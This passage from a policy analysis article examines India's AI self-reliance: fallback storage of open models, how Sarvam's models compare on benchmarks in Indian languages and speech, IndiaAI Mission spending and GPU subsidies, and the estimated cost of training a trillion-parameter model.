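In June a subscription to OpenAI or Google was enough, because the order applied to only one company. If an order covered all American suppliers, an organisation would need a model that it or an Indian host could run. Storing one costs almost nothing, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The government could keep copies of the best open models, test them and replace them every few months, so that Indians would still have a recent version if the developers stopped publishing.

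Running the stored model costs more. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 13 chips. A practical system would use 16 to leave room for users' requests. At $25,000 each, those would cost $400,000 before servers, networking and electricity. A large bank could afford that, while a clinic that couldn't could pay an Indian host for emergency access to some capacity.

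The government wouldn't need to leave chips idle either. The IndiaAI Mission's shared pool contains about 38,000 GPUs, and the contracts could let ministries take over 5 per cent of them in a crisis. That would provide about 1,900 chips, nearly as many as Sarvam's Blackwells, and researchers could use them the rest of the time. Officials would have to connect the substitute to systems such as pensions in advance and practise the changeover, so that it would be ready when a crisis began.

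These measures would cover call centres, translation, office work and most programming. They would not give a bank a model as capable as Mythos, because no one can store a model that its developer has never released. Cyber defence is therefore the best reason to pay for a very large Indian model, but only if that model finds more flaws than the foreign models the IT ministry can already use.

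## How good Indian models are and what they cost

Sarvam hasn't yet released the trillion-parameter model that is meant to do such work, so its two existing models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, are the best guide to what it can build. On the company's own tests, they roughly match open models of similar size from the United States and China, but independent testers have ranked them lower. The computing for the final training run of a trillion-parameter model might cost only ₹58 crore, but the whole project could cost many times that.

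### Sarvam's two models

Both models use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. In Sarvam's models, the layers that hold most of the parameters contain 128 separate groups, or experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion of its parameters on each token, according to Sarvam AI's technical post. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion, according to *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), a review by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

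The design saves arithmetic but not memory. Each token takes about as much calculation as in an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, but the chips have to hold all 105 billion parameters because the next token might need any of the experts. Training is also harder. If the router sends more tokens to a few experts early on, those experts improve faster, so the router sends them even more, and the others get little training. Sarvam's engineers added a correction that steers tokens towards underused experts.

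The company trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 16 trillion. The text included code, web pages, mathematics and specialised material, and what the company calls a substantial share was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Some of the text was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it for training.

The table shows some of the scores Sarvam published from its own comparison of the 105B with three open models of similar size. Most of the figures are percentages.

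| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (China) | GPT-OSS-120B (US) | Qwen3-Next-80B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
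| Customer-service tasks (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

These are good results for a company that had never trained a model this large. Sarvam 105B matched its three rivals on science, knowledge and mathematics, and beat them on customer-service tasks, which are close to what Sarvam sells. It was well behind two of them at fixing software bugs.

Questions from public tests may end up in a model's training data, so Sarvam also tested its 105B model on the January 2026 JEE Main, an engineering entrance exam held seven months after the model's training data ended. The model got 70 of 75 questions right on the first attempt. Because it accepts only text, Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the diagrams in 12 of the questions in words. The exam is demanding, but its questions follow familiar patterns that a model can learn from decades of past papers.

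### How far behind the leaders

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam 105B at 18 and Sarvam 30B at 12 on its general index. Sarvam's previous model, which the company adapted from a French one, had scored 8. GPT-OSS-120B, which is close to Sarvam 105B in Sarvam's own table, scored 33 on the same index, and the best closed models scored about 57.

The two sets of results differ so much partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis combines many tests, including long tasks with tools and questions where confident wrong answers lose points. Sarvam chose which tests to publish, and developers train hardest for well-known ones. The independent index is probably the better guide for a buyer who doesn't know exactly what the model will be used for.

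Sarvam also compared the 105B with larger models, but chose ones from the first half of 2025. It acknowledged that the newest models were built with much bigger computing clusters and budgets. Even against the older models, the 105B scored lowest at fixing bugs, with 45 per cent compared with 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Anthropic had reported 49 per cent for one of its models in October 2024 and 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Sarvam 105B scored 11.2 per cent, while Google reported 37.5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

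On software, Sarvam was more than a year behind when it released the 105B, and Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. Sarvam has also updated the 105B. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists no score for it on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, so it can't be compared directly with the leaders of late 2026 on that index.

The gap in software matters most for the trillion-parameter model, because finding security flaws takes many of the same skills as fixing bugs. A larger model should narrow the gap, but software has been Sarvam's weakest area.

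### Other models with public support

The government is supporting 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. Besides Sarvam's models, the IT minister's list for Parliament included a speech-to-speech model from the Bengaluru company Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). BharatGen's Param-1 has only 2.9 billion parameters, Outlook Business reported. On 26 November 2026 the government launched Chariot Artificial Intelligence's Chariot-1 models, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

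It is hard to tell which of these models is best because Indian developers report results from different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found little overlap between these tests and no widely accepted standard. Sarvam reported results on MILU, a test of Indian-language understanding, for its smaller model but not its larger one. Another test covers both a Sarvam model and a BharatGen model, but some of its authors work with BharatGen.

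*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares Sarvam's and Gnani's models with models from Google, Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba on the same tests, and its code has been released so that others can repeat them. The IT ministry could require every company it subsidises to publish results on one such set of tests. This would cost almost nothing, and taxpayers would learn much more from the results than from a launch event.

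### Why Hindi can cost more than English

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it showed how many tokens the same short greeting took in different languages. With the previous model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the greeting took 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi, so at the same price per token it cost 3.3 times as much in Hindi. The new tokenizer reduced the counts to 24 in English and 31 in Hindi, so the Hindi greeting cost 1.3 times as much.

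Extra tokens also leave less room for the rest of a conversation or document. They slow replies too, and a farmer on a voice call would notice the delay before the added cost became obvious to anyone.

Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 of India's official languages. The company says the tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open-source tokenizers, especially in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Because users pay per token, this can make text much cheaper to generate. In November's price list, Google's Gemma 4 31B cost about three and a half times as much per output token as Sarvam 105B. If Gemma also needed twice as many tokens for a sentence in Santali, the sentence would cost about seven times as much.

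Such an advantage may not last, since OpenAI removed most of Hindi's extra cost in a single release. Foreign companies have much less commercial reason to do the same for smaller languages.

### Tests of Indian-language text

Sarvam AI claims its clearest lead in Indian languages. Its researchers translated 110 English questions into 22 languages, each in both its own script and the Roman letters people often use for messages. They used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct language, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average, and the 30B won 89 per cent.

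Using a rival's model as judge was a sensible precaution, but the questions were first written in English, so they test a model's ability to discuss general subjects in Tamil more than its knowledge of Tamil Nadu. A wrong answer can also win because it is fluent.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, published in August 2026, tested factual knowledge instead, comparing Sarvam 30B with Google's Gemma 4 31B in ten languages, including English. In English, Gemma got 62.2 per cent right and Sarvam 48.7. In the Indian languages, Gemma's lead grew to between 17 and 28 percentage points and was largest in Hindi. In Tamil, the weakest language for both, Gemma got 56.9 per cent and Sarvam 33.2.

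Sarvam 30B was trained with special attention to Indian languages, yet it fell further behind Gemma in those languages than in English. Bias in the judge, an older Gemma model that might have favoured answers in a familiar style, could hardly explain a gap of 28 points on factual questions. A better defence of Sarvam 30B is that it needs much less computation. The two models take up similar amounts of memory, but Gemma uses all of its roughly 31 billion parameters on every token, about 13 times as many as Sarvam 30B uses. A company answering millions of simple calls might reasonably accept less knowledge to save that much computation, especially if its software looks up the facts elsewhere.

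Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap closed model from 2025, did better than either, leading the English ranking by almost 25 points. Sarvam 105B would probably have done better than the 30B, since larger models can store more facts.

The results for the 105B are more favourable in *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tested whether models could turn an ordinary question into a command that retrieves the right answer from a database. Sarvam 105B scored an average of 7 points lower in five Indian languages than in English. That was close to the drops for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5 points) and GPT-5.4 Mini (6.1), and much smaller than the drop for Google's older Gemma 3 (18.6). But Sarvam got only 20 per cent right in English, so losing 7 points cut its score by more than a third.

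Foreign models had weaknesses too. In November 2025, OpenAI tested leading models on questions that Indian experts had written about local culture and everyday life. The best, its own GPT-5, scored about 35 per cent. OpenAI had deliberately kept questions that its models tended to get wrong, so the score exaggerates the problem, but it suggests there was still room for an Indian company to do better.

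### Tests of speech

Speech is a fairer test of Sarvam's business, because most of its customers use its systems for phone calls. The usual measure is the word error rate. A program that makes two errors in a ten-word sentence has a rate of 20 per cent, and wrong, missing and extra words all count as errors.

*SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared four systems on recordings in 17 Indian languages. The table gives their error rates, in per cent, for six of the languages. IndicConformer is a free model from AI4Bharat, the open-source project that Kumar co-founded, and SraVaani is the researchers' own system.

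| Language | Hours of test audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 51.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 32.3 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| Kannada | 13.9 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Gujarati | 12.6 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Assamese | 5.1 | 23.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| Konkani | 0.2 | 80.9 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 54.7 |

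Sarvam and Google tied in Hindi and were almost level in Bengali and Gujarati. Sarvam was better in Kannada and clearly better in Assamese. It was also far ahead in Konkani, but the researchers had only 11 minutes of Konkani audio, and every system got more than half the words wrong. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if Google works hardest on the languages with the most customers.

The free model, released by researchers in India, had the best Indian results in this comparison and beat Sarvam's in all six languages. Sarvam has since announced a newer version, which may have changed the ranking, and businesses also pay for speed, support and reliable service. But a government department that wants Indian speech recognition may not have to buy it from Sarvam.

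### The 57 per cent

Raghavan told his audience in Bengaluru that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Business Standard's report of the speech gives no source for the figure. It probably comes from the *Internet in India* survey by the research firm Kantar and the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body. The survey found that 57 per cent of urban internet users preferred content in regional languages.

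If that is the source, Raghavan changed its meaning. The survey was about content such as videos and news, not AI, and the figure covers only people in towns and cities. The share for AI could be higher once villages are included, because people there are less likely to know English, and it could be lower among programmers and students, who use AI the most. His general point still holds, since hundreds of millions of Indians can't comfortably use an English chatbot, whatever the exact percentage. But the figure isn't evidence that they would choose an Indian company's model over ChatGPT in Hindi.

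### Where the public money goes

The government has been slow to spend the IndiaAI Mission's budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.1 billion at ₹95 to the dollar). According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the Mission spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the second year but later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore. It budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third, which ends in March 2027. Even if the Mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its money in three of its five years.

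More than 40 per cent of the total is for computing. Private data-centre companies buy most of the GPUs and bid to rent them out by the hour, and the government pays part of the user's bill. Officials often quote a price of ₹65 an hour, as Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance* does, which is roughly what a user pays for an average chip after the subsidy. The average winning bid was about ₹115 and the price of an H100 about ₹140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Vaishnaw put the world price at $2.50 to $3 when he announced the scheme, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, so the Indian price is low even without the subsidy.

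Accounts of how much of a model builder's computing bill the state pays differ widely. The Press Information Bureau put the support at up to 25 per cent. An early record in *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* shows a bill of ₹246.71 crore for Sarvam and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent. Outlook Business later reported that model builders get 100 per cent. The government's more recent figure for its support to Sarvam is almost the same as the whole bill, so 100 per cent is probably right in Sarvam's case.

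The state expects 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for the computing, through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later, Free Press Journal reported. That stake is worth roughly what the computing cost, so the government would be paying about the same price as June's private investors. But it took its risk earlier, before Sarvam had trained either model, and a private investor would normally have asked for a discount for that.

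Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that 16 of the 304 approvals ThePrint examined, all for model builders, accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed computing subsidies, or 83 per cent. Government departments and state-owned companies accounted for another 12.5 per cent. Researchers' share was about ₹10 crore, and some received ₹18 each.

Meanwhile, GPUs are idle. The Mission was once short of them because only about 17,400 of the 34,300 that companies had promised were running. But by October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government was planning to let the data-centre companies rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), users describe some of the likely reasons. Leases for adapting existing models ended after seven days, prices were unpredictable,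 and many of the chips were better suited to inference than to training large models.

The government intends to add 10,000 more GPUs and buy five years of time on them in advance. If it buys every hour, the 438 million GPU-hours would cost between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore, based on the prices an official mentioned for two kinds of chip, ₹57 and ₹168 an hour. That could use up most of the Mission's remaining budget. The purchase would also change the argument about who deserves computing time, because letting a doctoral student use an idle chip costs the government almost nothing once it has paid for the hours.

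A bigger source of money may be the Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which has ₹20,000 crore for 2026–27, twenty times the Mission's budget. It offers cheap long-term loans and some equity to private companies working in AI and other fields, including energy, quantum computing and biotechnology. Its managers will have to expect repayment, so it suits a company with paying customers better than one about to risk money on a training run. The scheme has also been slow to start, and its budget for the previous year was cut from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore.

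### What a trillion-parameter model would take

A common rule is that the number of arithmetic operations in training equals six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Sarvam has not announced how many active parameters its next model will have or how much text it will be trained on, so any estimate has to assume both. The low case below is close to Kimi K2, a Chinese trillion-parameter model from 2025. The high case assumes the new model uses the same share of its parameters on each token as Sarvam 105B. All three cases assume H100 chips that cost ₹140 an hour and perform 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of their rated maximum.

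| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 50 billion | 95 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Operations (trillion trillion) | 2.9 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| GPU-hours | 2.0 million | 4.2 million | 11.9 million |
| Days on 4,096 H100s | 20 | 42 | 121 |
| Cost | ₹28 crore | ₹58 crore | ₹166 crore |

The method gives reasonable estimates for models whose training GPU-hours are known. It predicts 2.3 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek reported 2.7 million for the same stage of training on similar chips.

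In the middle case, the final run would cost about $6 million, which Sarvam could easily afford. But that figure is misleading, because the final run can be a small part of the computing bill. By the same method, the final runs of Sarvam's 30B and 105B models together needed about 660,000 GPU-hours, worth ₹9 crore, or about a week on all 4,096 of its H100s. Sarvam's computing bill was ₹246.71 crore, enough to rent those H100s for six months.

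Much of the difference probably went on experiments. Engineers train many small models to find out which mixture of text works best before they commit thousands of chips to a large one. Some large runs go wrong, and the engineers have to return to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. Afterwards, reinforcement learning requires the model to write huge numbers of practice answers. Writing synthetic training text also takes GPU time. Rented chips cost the same while they sit idle during repairs. Sarvam may also have used some of the time for other models.

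If the total computing for the trillion-parameter model were the same multiple of its final training run, it would cost about ₹1,560 crore ($164 million). That is probably too high, because the number of small experiments needn't grow in proportion to the model's size. A few hundred crore seems more likely. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) puts the company's fundraising that year at $345 million, so Sarvam could pay for one such model without further subsidy. It couldn't pay for one every year unless its revenue grew enormously.

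Staff are another large expense. If each of the 40 people who work on Sarvam's models costs ₹1 crore a year, the team costs ₹40 crore a year, more than two thirds of the cost of the final training run in the middle case. The best of them could earn several times ₹1 crore a year in California.

Inference can soon exceed the cost of the final training run as well. Answering takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training, so inference would match the computation used in training after 60 trillion tokens. The model would reach that total in about four and a half months if it processed 450 billion tokens a day, the volume Sarvam says it handles for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Customers pay for those tokens, but Sarvam needs the chips before it has the customers.

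### American budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in about 13 hours.

The comparison is not very informative, because most of that money pays for data centres that serve customers around the world, and India doesn't need to match it to train a model. OpenAI's research budget is a better comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research, and that the final training runs of its released models used only a minority of the research computing. Even the high estimate of $164 million for Sarvam's next model is about a fortieth of that $7 billion, and OpenAI's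 spending has grown greatly since.

A company that follows the leading AI developers can save a lot of money, because the leaders have already found out what works and often publish it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. India can therefore probably afford good models a year or so behind the best. Keeping up with the best would require far more spending, and nothing in the Mission's accounts suggests that the government is considering it.

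### Other ways to spend the money

Sahdev would spend any additional money on data. He accepts that researchers and start-ups need subsidised computing, but he thinks India's chance to collect some kinds of data is disappearing. Machine-written text is filling the web and crowding out rare words and local usage. Old people who speak small languages are dying, and privacy rules will make large collections more expensive. He proposes that the state pay people to record their speech, with their consent, and digitise court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes.

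The test results support him. The systems in the speech comparison made the most errors in Konkani, which has little recorded speech to learn from, and more GPUs wouldn't have helped much. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that even 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if there is too little Indian-language text. Yet the Mission's budget for its data platform is only ₹199.55 crore, according to the website veda.ng, less than a twentieth of its budget for computing.

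Sahdev wants the recordings to be public, so Google and OpenAI could train on them too. Raghavan might see that as another export of data. But Konkani speakers would have several companies competing to understand them, and the Indian companies would no longer have to pay for recordings that only a much richer rival could afford. The state could charge foreign companies for a licence, although that would be hard to enforce.

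Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want public support to reach a much wider range of companies, including makers of chips, software libraries and security products. They ask why India doesn't have hundreds of start-ups checking whether AI services keep customers' data safe, when banks clearly need them. They also think the government relies too much on committees to choose who gets computing time.

Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY takes nearly the opposite view. He told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because advanced models benefit so much from scale. But the sum in dispute is smaller than it seems. Giving researchers ten times as much computing would cost about ₹91 crore, or 7 per cent of the subsidies already committed. Because some GPUs are idle, Sarvam might not have to give up any GPU time.
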